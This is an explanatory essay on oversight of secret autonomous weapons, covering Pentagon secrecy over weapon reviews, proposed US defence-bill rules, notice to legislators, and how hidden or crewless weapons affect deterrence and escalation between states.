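In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that putting opaque AI inside secret national security agencies makes it much harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, have good reasons for their decisions and answer for their mistakes. Engineers call a system a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it works. Much national security work is already a black box to the public because it is secret.

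Secrecy and the difficulty of explaining the software's decisions are separate obstacles to oversight, and removing one does not remove the other. A senator with full security clearance could read the patrol orders of the submarine that sank the ferry without learning why its software misidentified the ferry as a warship. An independent engineer might be able to find out why, but would not have clearance to see the orders. Officials who approve the weapon may not understand the software either, so they could mislead Congress without meaning to.

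Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with approval by the president and notice to Congress. This would make a senior person responsible for the decision and create a record of it. The Nicaragua case shows the limits of this model, since the mining had both presidential approval and notice to Congress. The model works only if legislators understand what officials tell them. For software, legislators would need test results and error rates in plain terms, and advisers who could explain them. Providing these is easier than explaining every decision the software makes, so legislators could understand at least some of how it performs.

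### What the Pentagon does not publish

The Pentagon's current targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the department has not published it. Officials approved it in April 2026, and its chapter on AI anticipates less human involvement in future. According to NDTV, the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition. The new edition warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. It also states that commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever automated tools they use. Legislators and outside experts could have debated these passages if the department had published them, but they learned of them only because Bloomberg obtained the document.

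The department also refuses to say which autonomous weapons have gone through senior review under Directive 3000.09. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed one yet. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that after the 2023 revision, officials said they could not comment on any particular weapon and gave no reason. One official said that reviews under the revised directive had begun but that the details were classified.

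There may be good reasons to hide the details of a particular weapon, but they do not obviously apply to yearly totals of the weapons the department has reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. Legislators could use those totals to see whether reviewers ever reject a weapon, and an enemy would learn little from them.

### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its version of the 2027 defense bill. The rules would write into law the review process now set by a directive, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the rules would effectively override parts of the president's June order to rewrite the current directive.

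According to Arms Control Today, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise each weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would also have to receive enough data to monitor the weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate rule would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

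As with the monitoring requirement in the president's June order, a silent submarine could comply with the supervision rules only if periodic contact was enough. It could follow the record-keeping rules more easily, because it could store its data until it returned. None of these rules would by itself ensure that Congress knew the navy had sent a submarine on patrol. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons worked against realistic enemies, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

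The rules are not yet law. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version stalled after a procedural vote failed. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending. If Congress has not passed a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The rules would then have a good chance of returning, because Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind much of the text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

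### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a more direct duty to inform legislators. When a state authorised an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure, it would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The notice would describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others, and confirm that officials had weighed that harm against the military advantage. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

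A written notice can reveal as little as Casey's sentence about the mines, so the committee would be able to question the weapon's reviewers in private. Malik and colleagues think officials can easily write a misleading summary but would find it hard to keep up a false story through repeated questioning. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this in secret oversight.

The proposal is about cyber weapons, but it would also suit a hidden submarine, because the duty to notify begins with the decision to deploy the weapon, whether or not anyone detects it. The committee would receive notice within three days, while most of a 90-day patrol lay ahead and a recall order might still reach the submarine. In the earlier example of the busy patrol, a committee member could ask why the navy had accepted an 86% chance of misidentifying at least one merchant ship.

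Few committees could legally receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most the US intelligence committees could, and only for intelligence operations, not military ones. Their count leaves out the congressional defense committees, which already receive the 48-hour notices about sensitive military cyber operations. Elsewhere, the laws that give committees access to secrets often bar them from current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, even after they end. France's may not see the government's instructions for current ones. Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units. Malik and colleagues classified the bodies themselves and only language models checked the results, so experts in each country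 might classify some cases differently.

Canada's law offers a model for reform. It lets a minister stop a committee from reviewing a current operation, but the minister must give reasons and lift the ban once the operation is over. Malik and colleagues would add the duty to notify at the start, so that a record always exists outside the executive. The law would also need to define when a silent submarine's operation is over, because a navy could keep a patrol officially open for years if the vehicle never came back. A fixed date for the review would prevent this.

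In the first version of the proposal, the duty applies only after the state has formally established who commands the weapon. Its designers recognise that a government could avoid the duty by never making that finding, so they would attach the duty to the authorisation itself. A government could still hide the operation from the committee, as White House staff did with their help for the Contras. The committee would then depend on someone who knew about the operation and was willing to report it.

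## How does low detectability change deterrence and escalation between states?

A government that hides an attack from its own legislature usually wants to hide its role from the victim too. Hiding the attacker's identity weakens deterrence, which works by threatening an attacker with losses greater than its gains, because a victim can't easily punish an attacker it can't identify. But uncertainty about who attacked can also hold back escalation, in which a dispute becomes more violent or spreads. Writers therefore disagree about whether hidden weapons make a major war more or less likely.

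### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a government is considering a secret attack. Let G be what it would gain, C the cost of the victim's retaliation, and p the chance that the victim identifies it. The threat of retaliation deters the government if

p × C > G

The model is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely. If the gain from an attack is 10 and the penalty is 40, deterrence fails once p, the chance that the attacker is identified, drops below 10/40, or 25%. A missile attack launched in plain view, with p close to 100%, carries an expected penalty of about 40. An attack by a silent submarine with a 20% chance of being identified carries an expected penalty of only 8, so it looks worthwhile.

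The victim could try to compensate by threatening harsher retaliation. If p fell to 10%, it would have to threaten harm of more than 100. But the threat would deter few attackers, because few would believe that a state would start a major war over one sunken ferry.

### What the model omits

Attackers do not always want to stay anonymous. Glennon (2013), in *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation*, points out that leaders like to take credit for their successes and want to deter rivals, so secrets leak. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In 2012 the *New York Times* confirmed that the United States and Israel were behind it. An attacker that wants concessions also has to demand them, and others can then suspect whoever would benefit.

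Victims can guess from motive and opportunity even when they have no physical evidence. *Honing Cyber Attribution* argues that it may be possible to estimate in advance how likely a particular state is to be behind an attack. A government can also retaliate on evidence that would not satisfy a court. Suppose it identifies the attacker 20% of the time and, in half of the remaining cases, guesses correctly and retaliates anyway. The chance of punishment is then

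0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60

and the expected cost rises from 8 to 24, which is enough to deter an attack worth 10.

Guessing also means sometimes punishing the wrong state, which can undo the benefit. Suppose a state expects a 60% chance of punishment if it attacks, and a 40% chance of being punished for another state's attack if it does not. Attacking raises its risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 8, so deterrence fails again. *Honing Cyber Attribution* also argues that punishment deters only if it is clearly linked to what the target did.

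States can also discourage attacks without threatening punishment. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists three ways that depend much less on identifying the attacker: good defences, economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, and norms against certain kinds of attack. In the model, a defence that halves the attacker's expected gain to 5 lowers the chance of identification needed to deter an attack to 12.5%. Defence is harder against a machine that nobody can find, but a navy can still escort its ships or route them away from likely patrol areas.

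### Why concealment may encourage attacks

Glennon thinks the laws of war work mainly because states can usually tell who broke them. An attacker who can be identified risks retaliation, legal penalties and a damaged reputation. In his view, anonymity removes all three risks. He was writing about cyberattacks, but the Hoover Institution essay described earlier extends his warning to physical weapons.

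Weak attribution also lets an attacker frame someone else. *State-level Cybersecurity* (Glennon, 2012) describes how a government can plant a "false flag" in a virus's code to make the attack appear to come from another country. A navy could do something similar by firing a torpedo that its rival also uses. Two states already close to war might then fight over an attack that neither carried out.

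Even if investigators eventually identify the state responsible, the delay may protect it from retaliation. Glennon observes that the longer identification takes, the less likely states are to respond with force. The United States bombed Libya in April 1986, ten days after an attack on a Berlin nightclub that it blamed on the Libyan government. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in December 1988 and killed 270 people, investigators took years to establish Libya's involvement, and the American and British governments pursued the suspects through the courts. The cases differ in other ways, so they illustrate Glennon's claim but don't prove it.

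Glennon also expects victims to tolerate a series of small, mysterious attacks because the harm builds up gradually and they cannot quickly tell whom to blame. A hidden vehicle that damaged one undersea cable every few months might fit this pattern. A crewless vehicle would lower the attacker's risk further, since the attacker could not lose a crew and would probably face less opposition from its own voters.

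The argument is probably weaker for large weapons than for computer viruses. Many governments and criminals can write malicious code, but only a few navies could keep a 20-metre armed submarine at sea for months, so a victim would start with a short list of suspects. A torpedo also leaves parts on the seabed. Small drones built from common components are more like computer viruses in this respect.

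### How secrecy can keep a war small

Glennon acknowledges, against his own argument, that Stuxnet's anonymity made Iranian retaliation less likely, that the virus avoided the casualties of an air strike, and that it might have averted a full-scale war. A victim that can't name its attacker, or prefers not to, is under less pressure to retaliate.

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson shows that rivals sometimes keep each other's secret interventions quiet to stop a war from growing. His best-known case is the Korean War. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings against American aircraft. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the US government said nothing in public. If it had exposed them, many Americans would have demanded action against the Soviet Union, which had nuclear weapons.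 The Soviet Union also limited where its pilots could fly, partly to avoid their capture.

In Carson's account, the secrecy helped because each government knew roughly what the other was doing and could see it trying to limit the war. Those conditions may not hold for a hidden autonomous weapon. A government that doesn't know whose submarine sank its ship can't agree with the attacker, even tacitly, to keep the attack quiet. It also can't tell whether the sinking was a deliberate signal, a software error or the start of a larger attack. Carson's account applies better to a submarine that the other side has found and chosen not to mention.

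The intelligence historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey is the New Black* (2018) that deniability was often implausible even during the Cold War, and that leaders have found uses for the ambiguity an implausible denial creates. In early 2014, soldiers without insignia took over key sites in Crimea. President Putin called them local self-defence forces, then acknowledged the role of Russian troops that April. Most foreign governments already believed the soldiers were Russian, but the denial still complicated the response while Russia took control. An implausible denial can also frighten an opponent, because the opponent can tell who is acting and sees that they are willing to continue.

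A victim may know who attacked it and decide that pretending otherwise is safer, which undermines the simple model's assumption that identification leads to retaliation. That restraint may prevent a war, but the attacker also learns that it can probably attack the same way again.

The overall effect on the risk of war depends on how many more attacks concealment encourages and how much less dangerous it makes each one. Suppose two rivals would openly attack each other twice in ten years, and each attack would have a 10% chance of starting a war. The chance of war over the decade would be 19%. If concealment raises the number of attacks to ten but lowers the chance to 3% each, the risk rises to about 26%. At 1% each, it falls to about 10%. Carson's cases make it plausible that concealment makes each attack less dangerous, but neither he nor Glennon gives rates that could show which effect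 is larger.

### Losing a drone compared with losing a crew

Experiments give better evidence on the narrower question of how a state reacts when a rival destroys its crewless aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. The fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia.

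Only the aircraft differed between the teams. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

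The players' discussions suggest why. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. Players who had lost a crew talked about American resolve and the duty to bring back the dead, and were more willing to risk a wider conflict.

Seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, or about 3%. In a survey experiment, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

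Real incidents fit this pattern, though each has other possible explanations. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, which cost about $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. But he also said that he had called off air strikes because they might kill 150 Iranians, so the risk to Iranian lives mattered too.

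The players were all American, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. The players were also planners who did not answer to voters. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected little retaliation. Crewless aircraft may therefore cause more incidents that are each easier to contain.

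### What the wargames leave open about hidden weapons

The wargames tested neither concealment nor autonomy. The players knew who had destroyed their aircraft and where it had been. A navy that loses contact with a silent, uncrewed submarine, however, might not know for weeks whether an enemy sank it or a pump failed. That uncertainty and the absence of a crew would make it easier to say nothing about the loss. The uncertainty might also lead a suspicious government to blame a rival for an accident.

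The results also concern the loss of a machine, not an attack by one. If an autonomous submarine sinks a ferry, the victim has lost people even though the attacker has not, so it might respond much as the teams that lost four airmen did. The attacker could blame the software, and that explanation would give the victim a reason for restraint, but the victim probably would not believe it after several such errors.

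Crewless weapons may also be worse at sending warnings. Military Times reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed bomber over a similar crewless one because risking a crew showed that the United States was serious. A hidden weapon sends no warning unless its owner announces it, which gives up some of the concealment.

### The underwater glider that China seized

China's 2016 seizure of the American glider whose legal status was disputed is also an example of two governments containing the loss of an uncrewed vehicle at sea. The USNS *Bowditch*, a survey ship, was about to recover two gliders when a Chinese naval vessel that had been following the ship launched a small boat and took one. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, without success. The glider cost about $150,000 and collected data such as temperature and salinity, which is useful for hunting submarines by sound.

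The United States protested, and China returned the glider after five days. Donald Trump, then president-elect, first accused China of stealing it and then wrote that China should keep it. Neither government threatened force. The outcome fits the results of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, and the seizure supports his finding that rivals may be more willing to interfere with crewless machines. China would have taken a much larger risk by seizing the *Bowditch* and its crew.

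But the two countries have also contained a more serious incident. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after they landed on Hainan. That crisis took longer to resolve and required a carefully worded American letter of regret, but it did not lead to fighting either. The glider incident was also easy to attribute because it happened in front of the American crew. If the glider had vanished, the United States could not have protested to anyone with confidence. If it had been armed, the incident would have been more serious for both countries.

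### Why hidden missile submarines can prevent war

Nuclear missile submarines show that low detectability can strengthen deterrence. A country's enemies may know where its airfields and missile silos are, and might hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack. But if they can't find its submarines, they have to expect nuclear retaliation. The country can also wait during a crisis, instead of firing its missiles for fear of losing them.

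Unlike the state whose silent submarine sinks a ferry, Britain hides only the location of its missile submarines. It tells everyone that it has them and keeps at least one on patrol, so an attacker would know exactly who was going to retaliate. In the simple model, p is close to 100% and C is enormous.

Vehicles that could follow these submarines unnoticed would weaken this kind of deterrence. A state that thought a rival was tracking its submarines might disperse them in a hurry during a crisis, or feel pressure to launch before it lost them. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to create new ways of threatening missile submarines. They add that the possibility of such a strike would increase distrust between nuclear powers, even if an attacker had little confidence that it would work.

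Navies have long been interested in hunting submarines with crewless vessels. A US military research programme developed Sea Hunter to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for several months at a time (UNIDIR, 2015). Sea Hunter sails on the surface, where the state that owns the submarine can see it. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) describe US plans to use large underwater vehicles against submarines as well. They also foresee sensor networks that pass target locations to a few armed vehicles waiting in deep water nearby.

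A surprise attack would require finding nearly every submarine at once. Suppose a country has four at sea, and a rival has an independent 90% chance of knowing where each one is at a given moment. The chance that it knows where all four are is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

so there is still a 34% chance that at least one escapes, with enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the rival has only a 50% chance for each, at least one escapes 94% of the time. Countries that usually have a single submarine on patrol, such as Britain, have less protection from numbers, since the rival needs to find only one.

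If a hidden tracker stays silent, its owner doesn't know where to aim at the submarine it is following, but regular reports could reveal the tracker. The tracker could carry out the attack itself when it received a broadcast order, but its owner would have to trust that it was still in position and following the right vessel.

Past tracking of missile submarines did not cause a war. In 1969 the American submarine USS *Lapon* followed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. The Soviet Union later built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could patrol close to home, protected by other forces. Crewless trackers would be more worrying if they were cheap enough to follow a whole fleet continuously, which the United States could not do with crewed submarines alone.

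### How detectable are submarines now?

Experts disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. Researchers at the Australian National University predicted in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s, as many kinds of sensor improved and computers combined their data. Owen Coté, a submarine specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more sceptical about the threat to American submarines. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, he emphasised geography, which helps some navies track submarines much more than it helps others.

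The size of the ocean gives submarines an advantage. Suppose a missile submarine patrols an area of one million square nautical miles, and a drone can hear it from 2 nautical miles away. Each drone covers

π × 2² ≈ 12.6 square nautical miles

so watching the whole area at once would take about 80,000 drones, even without any overlap. If the drones could hear it from 20 nautical miles away, about 800 would be enough. A breakthrough in detection range would therefore matter far more than building a few hundred extra vehicles. The prototype seabed sonar described earlier has about that range, but against a faster and noisier submarine than one on a missile patrol.

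A navy does not have to search the whole ocean if it can start following a submarine as it leaves port or passes through a narrow strait. This is probably the more realistic use of crewless trackers, but the submarine's owner can also concentrate its defences in those places. A small electric vehicle could not keep up if the submarine sprinted away, and trying to would quickly drain its battery. Furgolle writes that current underwater drones are especially limited in endurance, among other areas.

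Governments are still investing heavily in submarines that depend on concealment. The United States is building Columbia-class missile submarines that it expects to operate into the 2080s, and Britain is also building a new class. Neither class would be worth its enormous cost if the navy expected rivals to find the submarines within a few years of launch. The best evidence about detection is secret, and a government with a successful method would have strong reasons to hide it. Based on public evidence, quiet submarines in the open ocean remain very hard to find, while noisy ones near a rival's sensors are much more vulnerable to detection.

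### When autonomous weapons react to each other

Altmann and Sauer mainly fear that autonomous weapons will escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. They imagine two hostile swarms of armed drones deployed close together. Each side's software has to determine within a fraction of a second whether the other is attacking, because waiting could mean losing the swarm. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a malfunction could lead one swarm to fire, and the other would fire back. Neither side could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because it could not run the enemy's software against its own.

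They point to similar accidents in civilian life. In 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, which continued until automatic rules paused trading. Stock exchanges can impose such rules on every trader, but no authority can impose them on two armies. During the Cold War, people had minutes or hours to check false alarms of a nuclear attack, and each time they decided against retaliating.

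Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid this outcome. Fast autonomous weapons could also destroy their own side's forces, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this gives commanders an incentive to keep people involved. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a drone has no fear and no need to save itself, so its programmers could have it hold fire longer than a soldier might, until an attack was certain. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept the military disadvantage of waiting. They also concede that escalation is not inevitable, and that the mechanism they describe does not apply when only one side has such weapons.

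Lin-Greenberg's results suggest another limit on escalation. If two swarms destroyed each other and nobody died, leaders might treat the battle as an expensive accident. However, in a RAND Corporation wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to unintended escalation. One game can show that this danger is plausible, but not how likely it is.

Machines that can't detect each other can't react to each other, so hidden weapons may be less prone to a rapid exchange of fire. But if they do meet, they may be very close, with little time to identify each other. Combat is also slower underwater. A torpedo travelling at 40 knots takes seven and a half minutes to cover 5 nautical miles, which might be long enough for a person to intervene if anyone were in contact. For an autonomous submarine on silent patrol, lack of contact is a bigger obstacle to human judgement than the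 speed of its software.

A more limited agreement could bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear forces, or keep rival swarms apart. Altmann and Sauer consider these options but think states would be unwilling to give up so much military capability, and they prefer a ban. Keeping armed autonomous vehicles away from missile submarines would protect the forces whose loss nuclear powers fear most, but no navy could check whether its rivals were complying without revealing where its own submarines were.
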